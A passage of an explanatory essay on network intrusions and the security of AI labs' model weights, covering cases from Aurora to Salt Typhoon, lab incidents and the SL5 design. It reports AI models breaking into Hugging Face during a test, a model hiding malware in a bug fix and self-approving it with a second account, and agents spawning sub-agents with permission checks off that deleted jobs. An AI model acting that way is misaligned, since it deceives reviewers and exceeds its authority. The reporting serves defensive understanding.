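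Criminals have used a cruder version of the idea. In August 2009, while Aurora was under way, antivirus companies reported a virus called Induc that infected Delphi, a set of programming tools. Any program built with an infected copy of Delphi carried the virus, and other programmers who ran that program could infect their own copies. The virus did little other damage, but software companies unknowingly shipped it to their customers.

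David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a practical test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. The test checks the suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, T, preferably one written by different people.

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result should behave exactly like A, although its machine code will look different, because T translates in its own way.
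2. Use this new program to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the copy of A that the company has been using.

If A has not been tampered with, the program from step 1 and the existing copy of A behave the same way because they come from the same source, so they should produce identical output from the same input. A match therefore shows that the copy in use corresponds to its source code. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the program from step 1 will not reproduce it, and the two files will differ.

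Wheeler's test works even if T has flaws, as long as T has no backdoor that recognizes A and alters it in a matching way, which is unlikely in an unrelated compiler. He used Intel's compiler to check GCC, which programmers use to build much of the world's free software. He also showed that the test detected a deliberately corrupted compiler. The test cannot find a backdoor written openly into the source code, so someone still has to read the source carefully.

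Reproducible builds extend the same kind of comparison to other programs. Two people who compile the same source code normally get slightly different files, because the tools record details such as the date or a folder name. Projects such as Debian Linux have removed many of these differences, so that anyone with the right source and tools can produce an identical file. Several people can then build a program on unrelated machines and compare the results. An intruder who has corrupted one company's build server would have to corrupt the other machines in the same way to avoid detection.

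These methods let a company test some of what it keeps after an intrusion instead of throwing everything away. But they take a lot of preparation, and few companies can reproduce all the software they depend on, least of all the parts they buy from others.

### How long intruders stay unseen

The length of an intruder's stay matters because old records and backups disappear. Security companies call this length dwell time, the number of days between the first break-in and its discovery. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time in the attacks it investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had got themselves hired as remote IT workers.

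A median is little help in judging how long the longest intrusions lasted. Suppose 100 companies discover intrusions, and 60 do so within two weeks. The median will be two weeks or less whether the other 40 intrusions lasted a month or ten years. The short cases are often ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. These criminals have to announce themselves to get paid, whereas spies have no reason to. Mandiant reports that in 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the criminals.

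The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. This isn't directly comparable with the medians, because a few very long stays can raise an average. Many of the intrusions outlasted the victims' records. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so one that finds an intruder on day 393 has lost the records of roughly the first ten months. Investigators often could not tell how the intruders had got in, so a company might clean its whole network and leave the original way in open.

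The Chinese state group Volt Typhoon stayed even longer in some networks, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory the Australian Cyber Security Centre published with American and other agencies. The group broke into organizations that run essential services in the United States and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly logged in with real accounts, much as the Aurora intruders had preferred to. Other intruders were inside the telecoms manufacturer Nortel for almost a decade and the software company SolarWinds for more than a year.

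All these figures leave out intruders nobody has found, so a six-year stay that is still undetected isn't counted in the median. Mandiant's numbers also cover only the cases it investigated. When Mandiant released a free tool for finding BRICKSTORM, its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, said he had no doubt that more organizations would discover they had been victims, according to CyberScoop.

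Some of the rise from 11 to 14 days may be due to better searching, which finds old intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long espionage cases and North Korean workers, but it can't say how many such cases it missed in earlier years.

### The German parliament

In 2015 intruders got so far into the network of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that newspapers reported it would have to be replaced. According to a chronology by the German news agency dpa, published by Basic Thinking (2016), the attack began in December 2014 or January 2015 with infected emails to the Left party's parliamentary group. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, thought no Bundestag computer was infected until April 30. The domestic intelligence service had already blocked a suspicious server on April 13, but nobody examined it closely. The parliament's own staff noticed strange connections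 on May 8. By then or soon after, the intruders had stolen many administrator passwords for the network's Active Directory.

A month later, anonymous sources in parliament told *Der Spiegel* that the malware was still sending data out, according to CIO's *German parliament may need to replace all software and hardware after hack* (2015). Other German media reported that the BSI had given up defending the network and that the parliament would need a new one. The Local's *Hackers ruin Bundestag computer network* (2015) collected reports that replacing the hardware would take months and cost millions.

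The parliament's president, Norbert Lammert, made the more modest announcement that staff would have to wipe and reinstall parts of the system, according to *German Parliament to wipe part of IT system amid hack attack* (2015). On the afternoon of Thursday, August 20, more than three months after the discovery, the parliament switched off its computer system and email until the following Monday. DW's *Bundestag IT system shut down* (2015) calls this maintenance and quotes Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, as saying that maintenance would not be enough.

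The parliament also changed the network's design. A government report quoted in *Germany fears Russia stole information* (2017) says the central premise of the rebuilding was that "one single compromised work computer" must not compromise the whole network. This is close to the lesson Google drew from Aurora. The public accounts don't explain how the parliament decided that the intruders had gone. But the shutdown gave its staff several days to change many things at once while nobody, presumably including the intruders, could use the system remotely.

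### The US phone companies

American phone companies could not shut down their networks for a weekend to clean them. Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine large carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump (Gallagher, 2026). The same article, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that a study commissioned by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks in 2022, and that the agency kept the study secret for four years.

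The government began investigating in the late spring of 2024. That December, officials confirmed that the intruders still had access and said they didn't know the full extent of it, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). They mostly advised the carriers to harden their networks, including through very basic steps such as keeping logs, listing all their devices and changing default passwords.

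T-Mobile seems to have done best. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues spent months searching for suspicious activity, then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of the system the intruders were using, as SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) recounts. T-Mobile later reported that the intruders had come in through another provider's connection by impersonating a trusted router at the edge of its network, and that they never reached customers' calls or messages. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that the company gave too little technical detail for anyone to check this account. The account is at least plausible, because T-Mobile found the intrusion early and had much less to clean.

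For the other carriers, the evidence conflicts. In 2025 Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the intruders as "largely contained" and "dormant" in the networks, according to The Verge Today's *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information*. A dormant intruder is better than an active one but still has a foothold, as the BRICKSTORM timer shows. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Senator Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he believed the intruders were still inside. He also said the intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments.

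AT&T and Verizon say their networks are now secure. Both hired Mandiant to assess them and refused to give the assessments to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Her February 2026 letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, says the companies apparently stopped Mandiant from cooperating with her too. She was fighting the repeal of security rules for carriers, so she had a reason to stress the danger. The companies may also have had a good reason to keep the assessments private, since a list of weaknesses would help another intruder. Still, the people who have seen the best evidence have not shown it to anyone who could judge it independently.

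Even a carrier that wanted to replace everything would struggle, because its routers carry emergency calls and cannot all be shut down at once. Cantwell's letter cites a warning by American and allied agencies that Chinese groups modify such routers to keep their access, so reinstalling office computers would leave the intruders' most important access in place. The letter also cites reports that carriers had done little because of the cost.

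### Microsoft

Microsoft chose to harden its existing systems, on a larger scale than any other company has described. It launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after discovering the Storm-0558 intrusion, and another group was inside its systems by the end of that month.

Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft's systems. By Microsoft's account, the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. It then read the email of senior managers and of legal and security staff through an old test application that still had broad permissions. It first searched for what Microsoft knew about the group itself. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and disclosed in March that the group had since used information from the stolen emails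 to reach some source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained passwords and other secrets that still worked, so closing the first route was not enough to keep the group out.

By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers, working full-time for 11 months, into the initiative, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work. The latest progress report came out in July 2026, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) summarizes it:

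- Logins that resist phishing now cover 99.97% of its pairs of users and devices.
- It has removed 1.4 million unused applications, the kind of leftover that Midnight Blizzard exploited.
- It has cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.
- It has isolated 98.7% of credentials so that they don't work across the boundaries between its environments.
- Its default settings stop 83% of its software build pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources.

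The work is far from finished after more than two and a half years. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the initiative's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress.

These numbers are impressive, and Microsoft is probably harder to break into now than in 2023. But like the US government's zero-trust goals, they measure what an organization has installed, not how many intruders get in or stay. The remaining gaps may also matter, because an intruder needs only one weak pipeline and may spend months looking for one of the 17% that can still fetch unapproved packages. Microsoft calls security a continuous discipline and has not announced when the work will be finished. That seems honest, but it also means there is no date by which the initiative would clearly have failed.

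### When official guidance says to rebuild

For a single computer, NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013) says organizations should generally rebuild the machine, rather than just remove the malware, if an attacker gained administrator-level access to it. They should also rebuild if a backdoor made such access available to anyone, if someone replaced system files, or if the machine still behaves oddly after cleaning.

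The guide is about individual machines, but an intruder who controls Active Directory has administrator-level access to almost every Windows computer in the company. Read literally, the guide's first condition would then require the company to rebuild all of them. Few companies do, and the guide leaves room for judgment.

CISA's 2021 incident response playbook for federal agencies lists reinstalling machines from trusted copies, rebuilding them from scratch and resetting passwords as ordinary steps in removing an intruder. For rootkits, malware that hides deep in a system, it says the hardware may need rebuilding too. It lets agencies decide which of these steps they need.

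CISA has been more specific in emergencies. In December 2020, after the discovery that intruders had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds' network monitoring software, it ordered agencies to treat every machine that the affected software monitored as compromised and rebuild it from trusted sources. This applied the clean-source rule, because the monitoring software often held the passwords to those machines. In May 2021 CISA published separate instructions for the worst-hit agencies, whose login systems the intruders had entered. It warned that evicting the intruders properly would be complex and would require the agencies to disconnect from the internet for three to five days. The Bundestag's shutdown in 2015 lasted about as long.

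Mandiant is not an official body, but it wrote much of the evidence above. Its *M-Trends* report advises companies to prepare before an attack by setting up an isolated environment, where they can clean and check systems before reconnecting them, and by keeping offline copies of their login systems. Otherwise a restored system may be infected again as soon as it rejoins the network. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives both standard cleanup and restarts on network appliances, which often have too little storage to keep a record of what happened for investigators.

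None of this guidance gives a clear threshold for abandoning a whole network. Whether to rebuild one machine depends on what the intruder could change. By the same reasoning, a company should consider a wider rebuild if the intruder controlled the systems that manage the rest of the network, or if the company's records don't go back far enough to rule this out. It can replace its login and management systems first and many ordinary machines later, as long as it treats those machines as untrusted until then.

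### What a rebuild cannot repair

Rebuilding the network doesn't take back what the intruder has copied. The company can change stolen passwords and keys, if it knows which ones they are, but this can be a large job. After the 2011 theft of its SecurID secrets, RSA offered many of its customers new login devices. Chip designs and trade secrets can't be changed in the same way, because their value lies in what they reveal.

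A rebuild also doesn't remove people whom a foreign government has recruited, or workers who lied to get their jobs. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's figures didn't need to break in, because their employers gave them accounts. A company that rebuilt its network would give such a worker a clean laptop and a new password along with everyone else. Protecting against such insiders takes identity checks, monitoring of what employees copy, and limits on what each job can access.

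Stolen source code causes harm more slowly. In multiple BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders logged in to internal code stores and downloaded whole repositories. Yoder and colleagues think this material could help the intruders find zero-day flaws, and Assured (2025) reports that the intruders were looking for the code of widely used business software. If they find a flaw, a rebuilt network that runs the same code will still have it. The company then has to find the flaw before the intruders use it, without knowing which parts of the code they have studied.

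## Are AI labs already compromised, and how well protected are they?

A foreign state has probably compromised at least one leading AI lab, whether through an employee, a supplier or a hacked computer. Nobody has published proof of this, or of the theft of a leading lab's best model. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that neither it nor any other leading developer can reliably stop the most capable state hackers.

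### What an intruder could take

A lab's most valuable possession is probably its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A lab produces them by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Using the finished model takes far less hardware, so whoever copies the weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it.

The thief also escapes many of the lab's safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the report, Anthropic offered one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer classifiers, and only invited organizations could use it because Anthropic had found it unusually good at hacking. Someone who stole the weights could run them without any classifiers.

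Model weights are large, which gives defenders a chance to catch a theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If data can leave the lab's systems at 100 megabytes a second, an intruder can copy the whole model in under three hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take almost four months.

A lab's other secrets are much smaller. They include the training code, the data, and the algorithms that make a model better or cheaper to train. A researcher could explain an important new method on one page, or remember it, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect it. More employees also have access to these secrets, because researchers need them for their work. Google had the same problem with its source code in 2009.

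Labs have recently acquired another kind of secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2, 2026, that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the cryptography that protects data. The White House and the companies said the next day that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but foreign intelligence services would presumably still want the details.

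### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging a lab's defenses comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker a lab at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab should stop | Rough size of the operation |
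|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

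The same country can be a level 4 attacker for one company and a level 5 attacker for another, depending on how badly it wants what the company has. Aurora looks more like level 4, since the intruders targeted at least twenty companies at about the same time and mostly used ordinary techniques once inside. A government that came to see advanced AI as decisive for its security might spend far more on attacking a single lab.

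RAND's security levels apply to model weights. A lab could protect the weights at level 4 and still have its best algorithms stolen through an engineer's laptop.

### Claims that China is already inside

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a small US company that advises the government on AI security, said that China had almost certainly penetrated all US frontier labs, which build the most advanced models. It based this on interviews, including with people who had worked in national security and at the labs. It published no forensic evidence, such as malware from a lab's network or logs of stolen files.

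Gladstone's claim is hard to weigh partly because "penetrated" could mean anything from having one informant in a lab's office to downloading its weights every month. The weaker claim is quite plausible. Leading labs employ hundreds or thousands of people and use many outside suppliers, and it would be surprising if Chinese intelligence had not tried to recruit some of them. Interviews are poor evidence for the stronger claim. Some of the people Gladstone spoke to may have known of secret investigations, but others may have been repeating what colleagues believed. An outsider cannot tell how many independent sources there were, and the newspaper reports on Google's stolen login code have the same problem.

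Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic before founding the research group Palisade, similarly thought in 2024 that thefts from the labs had probably already happened. This was an informed judgment rather than a report of a specific case, and it predates several of the safeguards that the labs now describe.

Security failures at similar companies are better evidence. State intruders have broken into both Google and Microsoft, and Google was slow to notice Linwei Ding's theft of its AI secrets. Both companies have much larger security teams than most AI labs. Several labs keep their models in data centers owned by Google, Microsoft or Amazon, so they also depend on those companies' security.

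One piece of evidence, however, weakly suggests that the labs' weights have not been stolen. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had been copying American models by distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires only customer accounts, not a network intrusion. A company that already had the weights of Claude or GPT would have much less reason to do this, which suggests that these six did not have them. But a spy agency might steal weights without sharing them with commercial companies.

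### What has come to light

The best-known confirmed intrusion at an AI lab happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their newest technology, and took details of its design. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

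If OpenAI was right, the hacker was no more than a level 2 or 3 attacker. That reflects worse on OpenAI's defenses at the time, because a state would have found them easier to breach. The case also shows that design secrets can leak from a place people wouldn't think of as secure storage.

Some later incidents began at suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, including the names and email addresses of some business customers. Anthropic had a more worrying case in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors at firms that label training data exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use Anthropic's models. They used the key to work with models outside their assignments,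 including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, which was one of Anthropic's most capable models.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights, saw no customer data and did not enter the company's core network. But Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Its own monitoring had apparently not caught some contractors using one of its most restricted models.

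According to the same Anthropic report, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms on which humans rate and test Claude's answers, and Anthropic's suppliers had vetted them, not Anthropic itself. The company wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of these firms. The work didn't require access to model weights, so such a job would not have given an intruder direct access to them, but it would have been a reasonable place for a patient one to start.

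Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI discovered a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing it and that the company fired him. The charge doesn't establish that he did it, or whom the recordings were for. Whoever planted the device seems to have thought the recordings were worth the risk, and checks on laptops or passwords would not have stopped them.

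Anthropic has also described attempts to get hired under false identities. "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted," it wrote in a filing before its November 2026 share listing, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It added that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. The filing is decent evidence that people are trying, although companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of.

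In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download, during a test for which researchers had turned off the safety guardrails. The break-in was serious, but it does not belong on a list of intrusions at labs, because OpenAI was the source of the attack and nobody stole anything from OpenAI.

It may nevertheless be evidence of a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI did not notice what its models had been doing for days until somebody had alerted the FBI. Like the models, a thief copying secrets would have to send traffic out of the company. OpenAI probably watches the systems that hold its weights more closely than a test environment, but I would be more reassured if the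 company had spotted the attack first.

In these incidents, outsiders and insiders repeatedly gained more access than the labs intended. None involved a confirmed theft of weights, and none has a publicly proven link to a foreign government.

### Why the lack of proof settles little

A thief who steals a model's weights copies them, so the lab's own model keeps working as before. The lab finds out only if it notices the intruder or the copying, or if the thief's use of the weights reveals the theft. A state that wanted to study the model, or run it for its own hackers, would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

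Even a lab that knows about a theft may not say so. OpenAI's forum breach became public more than a year later, and only because people talked to a newspaper. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June would count any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the US Attorney General can delay a disclosure for national security reasons. This rule now applies to Anthropic.

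The silence should do little to change anyone's mind. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a particular lab's weights, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate of theft to about 44%. If the chance of the public knowing were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

The lower figure for detection seems more accurate for a careful state service, but it would be too low for a clumsy thief or one who sold the weights or released them online. So the lack of reported thefts is some evidence that criminals have not taken and published the newest models, but weak evidence that intelligence agencies have not taken them.

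But silence does not support Gladstone's claim either, because a lab would expect to find no traces whether a good spy had been there or there had been no spy at all. It has to decide how to protect itself without knowing which is the case.

### What the labs say they have in place

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its August 2026 Risk Report, its second such report, lists ten controls on weights, as ai.rud.is summarizes it:

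- **On copying and access:** a limit on how fast data can leave, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, and restrictions on where cloud storage can be.
- **On people and devices:** hardware security keys, authorized devices only, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts.
- **On software and networks:** a list of approved programs that blocks all others, separate network segments, central monitoring for unusual activity, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

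Several of these resemble BeyondCorp's checks on devices and logins. Unlike the perimeter model, the rule about network locations only takes access away.

The limit on outgoing data addresses a problem that BeyondCorp mostly left open. An intruder on a hijacked laptop would pass the access checks, but he would still have to get a terabyte out under the limit. He could send it slowly, which would give the monitoring more time to detect him, or he could try to compress the file or find another way out.

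If two people must approve, an intruder needs more than one hijacked laptop. But in practice the rule only requires two accounts, and one attacker could control both. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed. In one run the model tried to slip malware into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account it controlled to approve the change. Getting control of two Anthropic employees' security keys is much harder than registering two accounts, but an intruder who had already spread to several laptops might manage it.

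Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of its list, without saying which six. It has good reason not to publish its weak points, but readers cannot tell whether the caveats are minor.

OpenAI has described fewer measures. In a 2024 post on its research infrastructure, it said it restricted outgoing traffic and could require several people to approve access to sensitive resources. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI also kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks, blocked all internet connections except those it had expressly approved, used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms, and limited who could know about or discuss particular projects.

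More of OpenAI's recent effort seems to have gone into physical security and staff. Constantin relays a November 2026 report by the same newspaper that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. These measures are sensible defenses against recorders and fake job applicants, but they would not stop someone who logged in from abroad with a working account.

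Google DeepMind has mostly published targets. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire, from level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The framework does not say which level Google's weights have reached. It also points out that one company's precautions achieve much less if its competitors do not take them, since a thief can go to whichever lab has the weakest security.

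Google has BeyondCorp, and the Ding case gave an unusual look at its defenses around AI work. Of the three labs, it has probably had the most years of practice defending against China. But BeyondCorp controls how employees reach internal applications, while weights sit mainly in data centers, and Google's public documents don't make clear how much of its protection covers them.

### Where the protection stops

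Anthropic built its current safeguards to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Its August report expressly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several new zero-day flaws. Aurora relied on a zero-day flaw, so a modern version could well fall outside what Anthropic promises to stop. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against these excluded attackers. It knows far less about its competitors' systems than its own, but a company would be unlikely to admit this about itself if it were not true.

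Outside reviewers seem to agree. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the story. Faisal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully" at that level.

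Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact score, since an outsider cannot see a well-run monitoring team and may also miss a forgotten server with a copy of the weights. It matters less for the larger point, because Anthropic and its critics both consider its defenses too weak to stop a determined state.

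Money and speed explain part of the gap. Rosen said that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). If only one lab accepted these delays, it might fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that the labs could do much more to protect themselves and that the government should require it.

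Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, whose security varies. Its models are getting better at hacking faster than defenses are improving, which helps its attackers. As the labs block distillation and check their customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The labs' use of AI agents has created a new kind of insider, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, often with an employee's permissions. In one case from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was not automatically monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents, so it found out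 only because the jobs had disappeared.

Anthropic believes this was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its later review of AI activity still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive machines. An intruder who controlled that employee's account could perhaps have given the agents a less noticeable task, such as only reading and copying files, which would not have left jobs missing.

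Anthropic has reported the most problems, but competitors that publish less may have the same gaps or worse ones, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is the least secure lab. After finding that the fault on its contractor platforms had switched off safety filters and their logs for eleven months, Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

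### What the new auditors will check

Outside audits could eventually give a better answer than leaks and company reports. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. In December they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

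The accord mainly covers what models might do, with much less on preventing their theft. According to the summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies must monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including any risks they create in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. An internal team checks these controls, the external auditor judges whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees both.

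None of these duties covers the theft of weights by a foreign state. An auditor could therefore find that a lab's controls work well while an intruder is copying its newest model. "Cybersecurity" here refers to attacks that the models could carry out or assist, rather than theft from the labs. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has the same emphasis, with auditors hired "to monitor model safety".

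The companies could still ask their auditors to hunt for intruders and try to copy the weights out, with access to the internal systems that RAND reportedly lacked. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, and that the companies have until the end of January to settle their minimum standards. The accord has no penalties, so a company that preferred not to know the results could leave these tests out and still meet every deadline.

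## What would a fresh environment for an AI lab require?

A fresh environment for an AI lab would need its own buildings, chips, network and accounts, and a way to check everything the lab brings in from the old environment. With enough money, a lab could probably put most of the infrastructure in place in a few years. The checks are harder, because nobody can yet reliably tell whether training data or an existing model contains something an intruder put there.

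The most detailed public design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that began work in March 2025 to help AI labs reach Security Level 5, RAND's highest. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out a preliminary version 0.1 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). They consulted security staff from the labs and thank people at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though this doesn't imply endorsement. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that a lab has to start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. A lab would have to build most of this new, although the standard is not a recovery plan for a compromised lab.

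### The assumed attacker

The Task Force plans for RAND's level 5 attacker. It adds that such an attacker's operatives may be years ahead of what is publicly known and can use access their government has built up over decades. Such an attacker might have a foothold at the lab's chip supplier before the lab places an order.

The Task Force mainly has in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. At that point, the Task Force argues, a model's value would come more from the research it does inside the lab than from serving customers. This assumption makes the rest of the design more practical, because a lab could run a model only for its own researchers on a network without internet access, but not a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people.

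The design protects model weights, as well as research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. It also protects the data that goes into a model, which an intruder could poison, and the model's outputs, which an intruder could use for distillation. The Task Force treats the models themselves as possible insider threats, since one might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at this threat.

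### A network with no outside connection

The whole environment is air-gapped, meaning no cable or wireless link connects it to the internet or the lab's other systems. It can span several sites, including an office in a city, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

An air gap would have disrupted Aurora early on, because the malware had to contact an outside server for instructions. But intruders have crossed air gaps, usually with something a person carried in. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the control systems of an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how it damaged the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. It could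 do this without sending anything out of the plant.

The Task Force puts smaller zones, which it calls Weight Enclaves, inside the network. Any system that reads the most sensitive weights directly must be in one, including systems for training a model, running the finished model (inference), and studying its internal workings. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and no network line may join two enclaves directly.

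An enclave runs only approved software. Someone has to test each program and sign it cryptographically before it goes in, and the AI chips check the signature before running the program. Researchers therefore can't write code in an enclave and run it immediately, which is how a lot of AI research works. They can do this in the outer part of the network, where AI models may also write and run experiments. Those experiments run on confined machines with few privileges and no direct access to the protected weights.

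A signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the code is harmless, so a backdoor that the testers miss will get a signature too. An intruder who controls the computer that sends work to an AI chip might also copy data out by running small approved operations, each harmless on its own, in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues write that current chips have no mechanism against this. They suggest having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or merging many small operations into larger ones that the lab can verify.

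### A cap on outgoing data

The last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would hold even if an intruder controlled all the software inside. This works only if the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to take out.

The Task Force has not chosen a number, so the rates below are only illustrations. They assume a one-terabyte model (a trillion bytes) and about six bytes per word of ordinary text.

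| Outbound limit, per second | Time to copy the model | Text the limit allows, per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes | 170 million words |
| 10 megabytes | 28 hours | 1.7 million words |
| 1 megabyte | 12 days | 170,000 words |
| 100 kilobytes | 116 days | 17,000 words |
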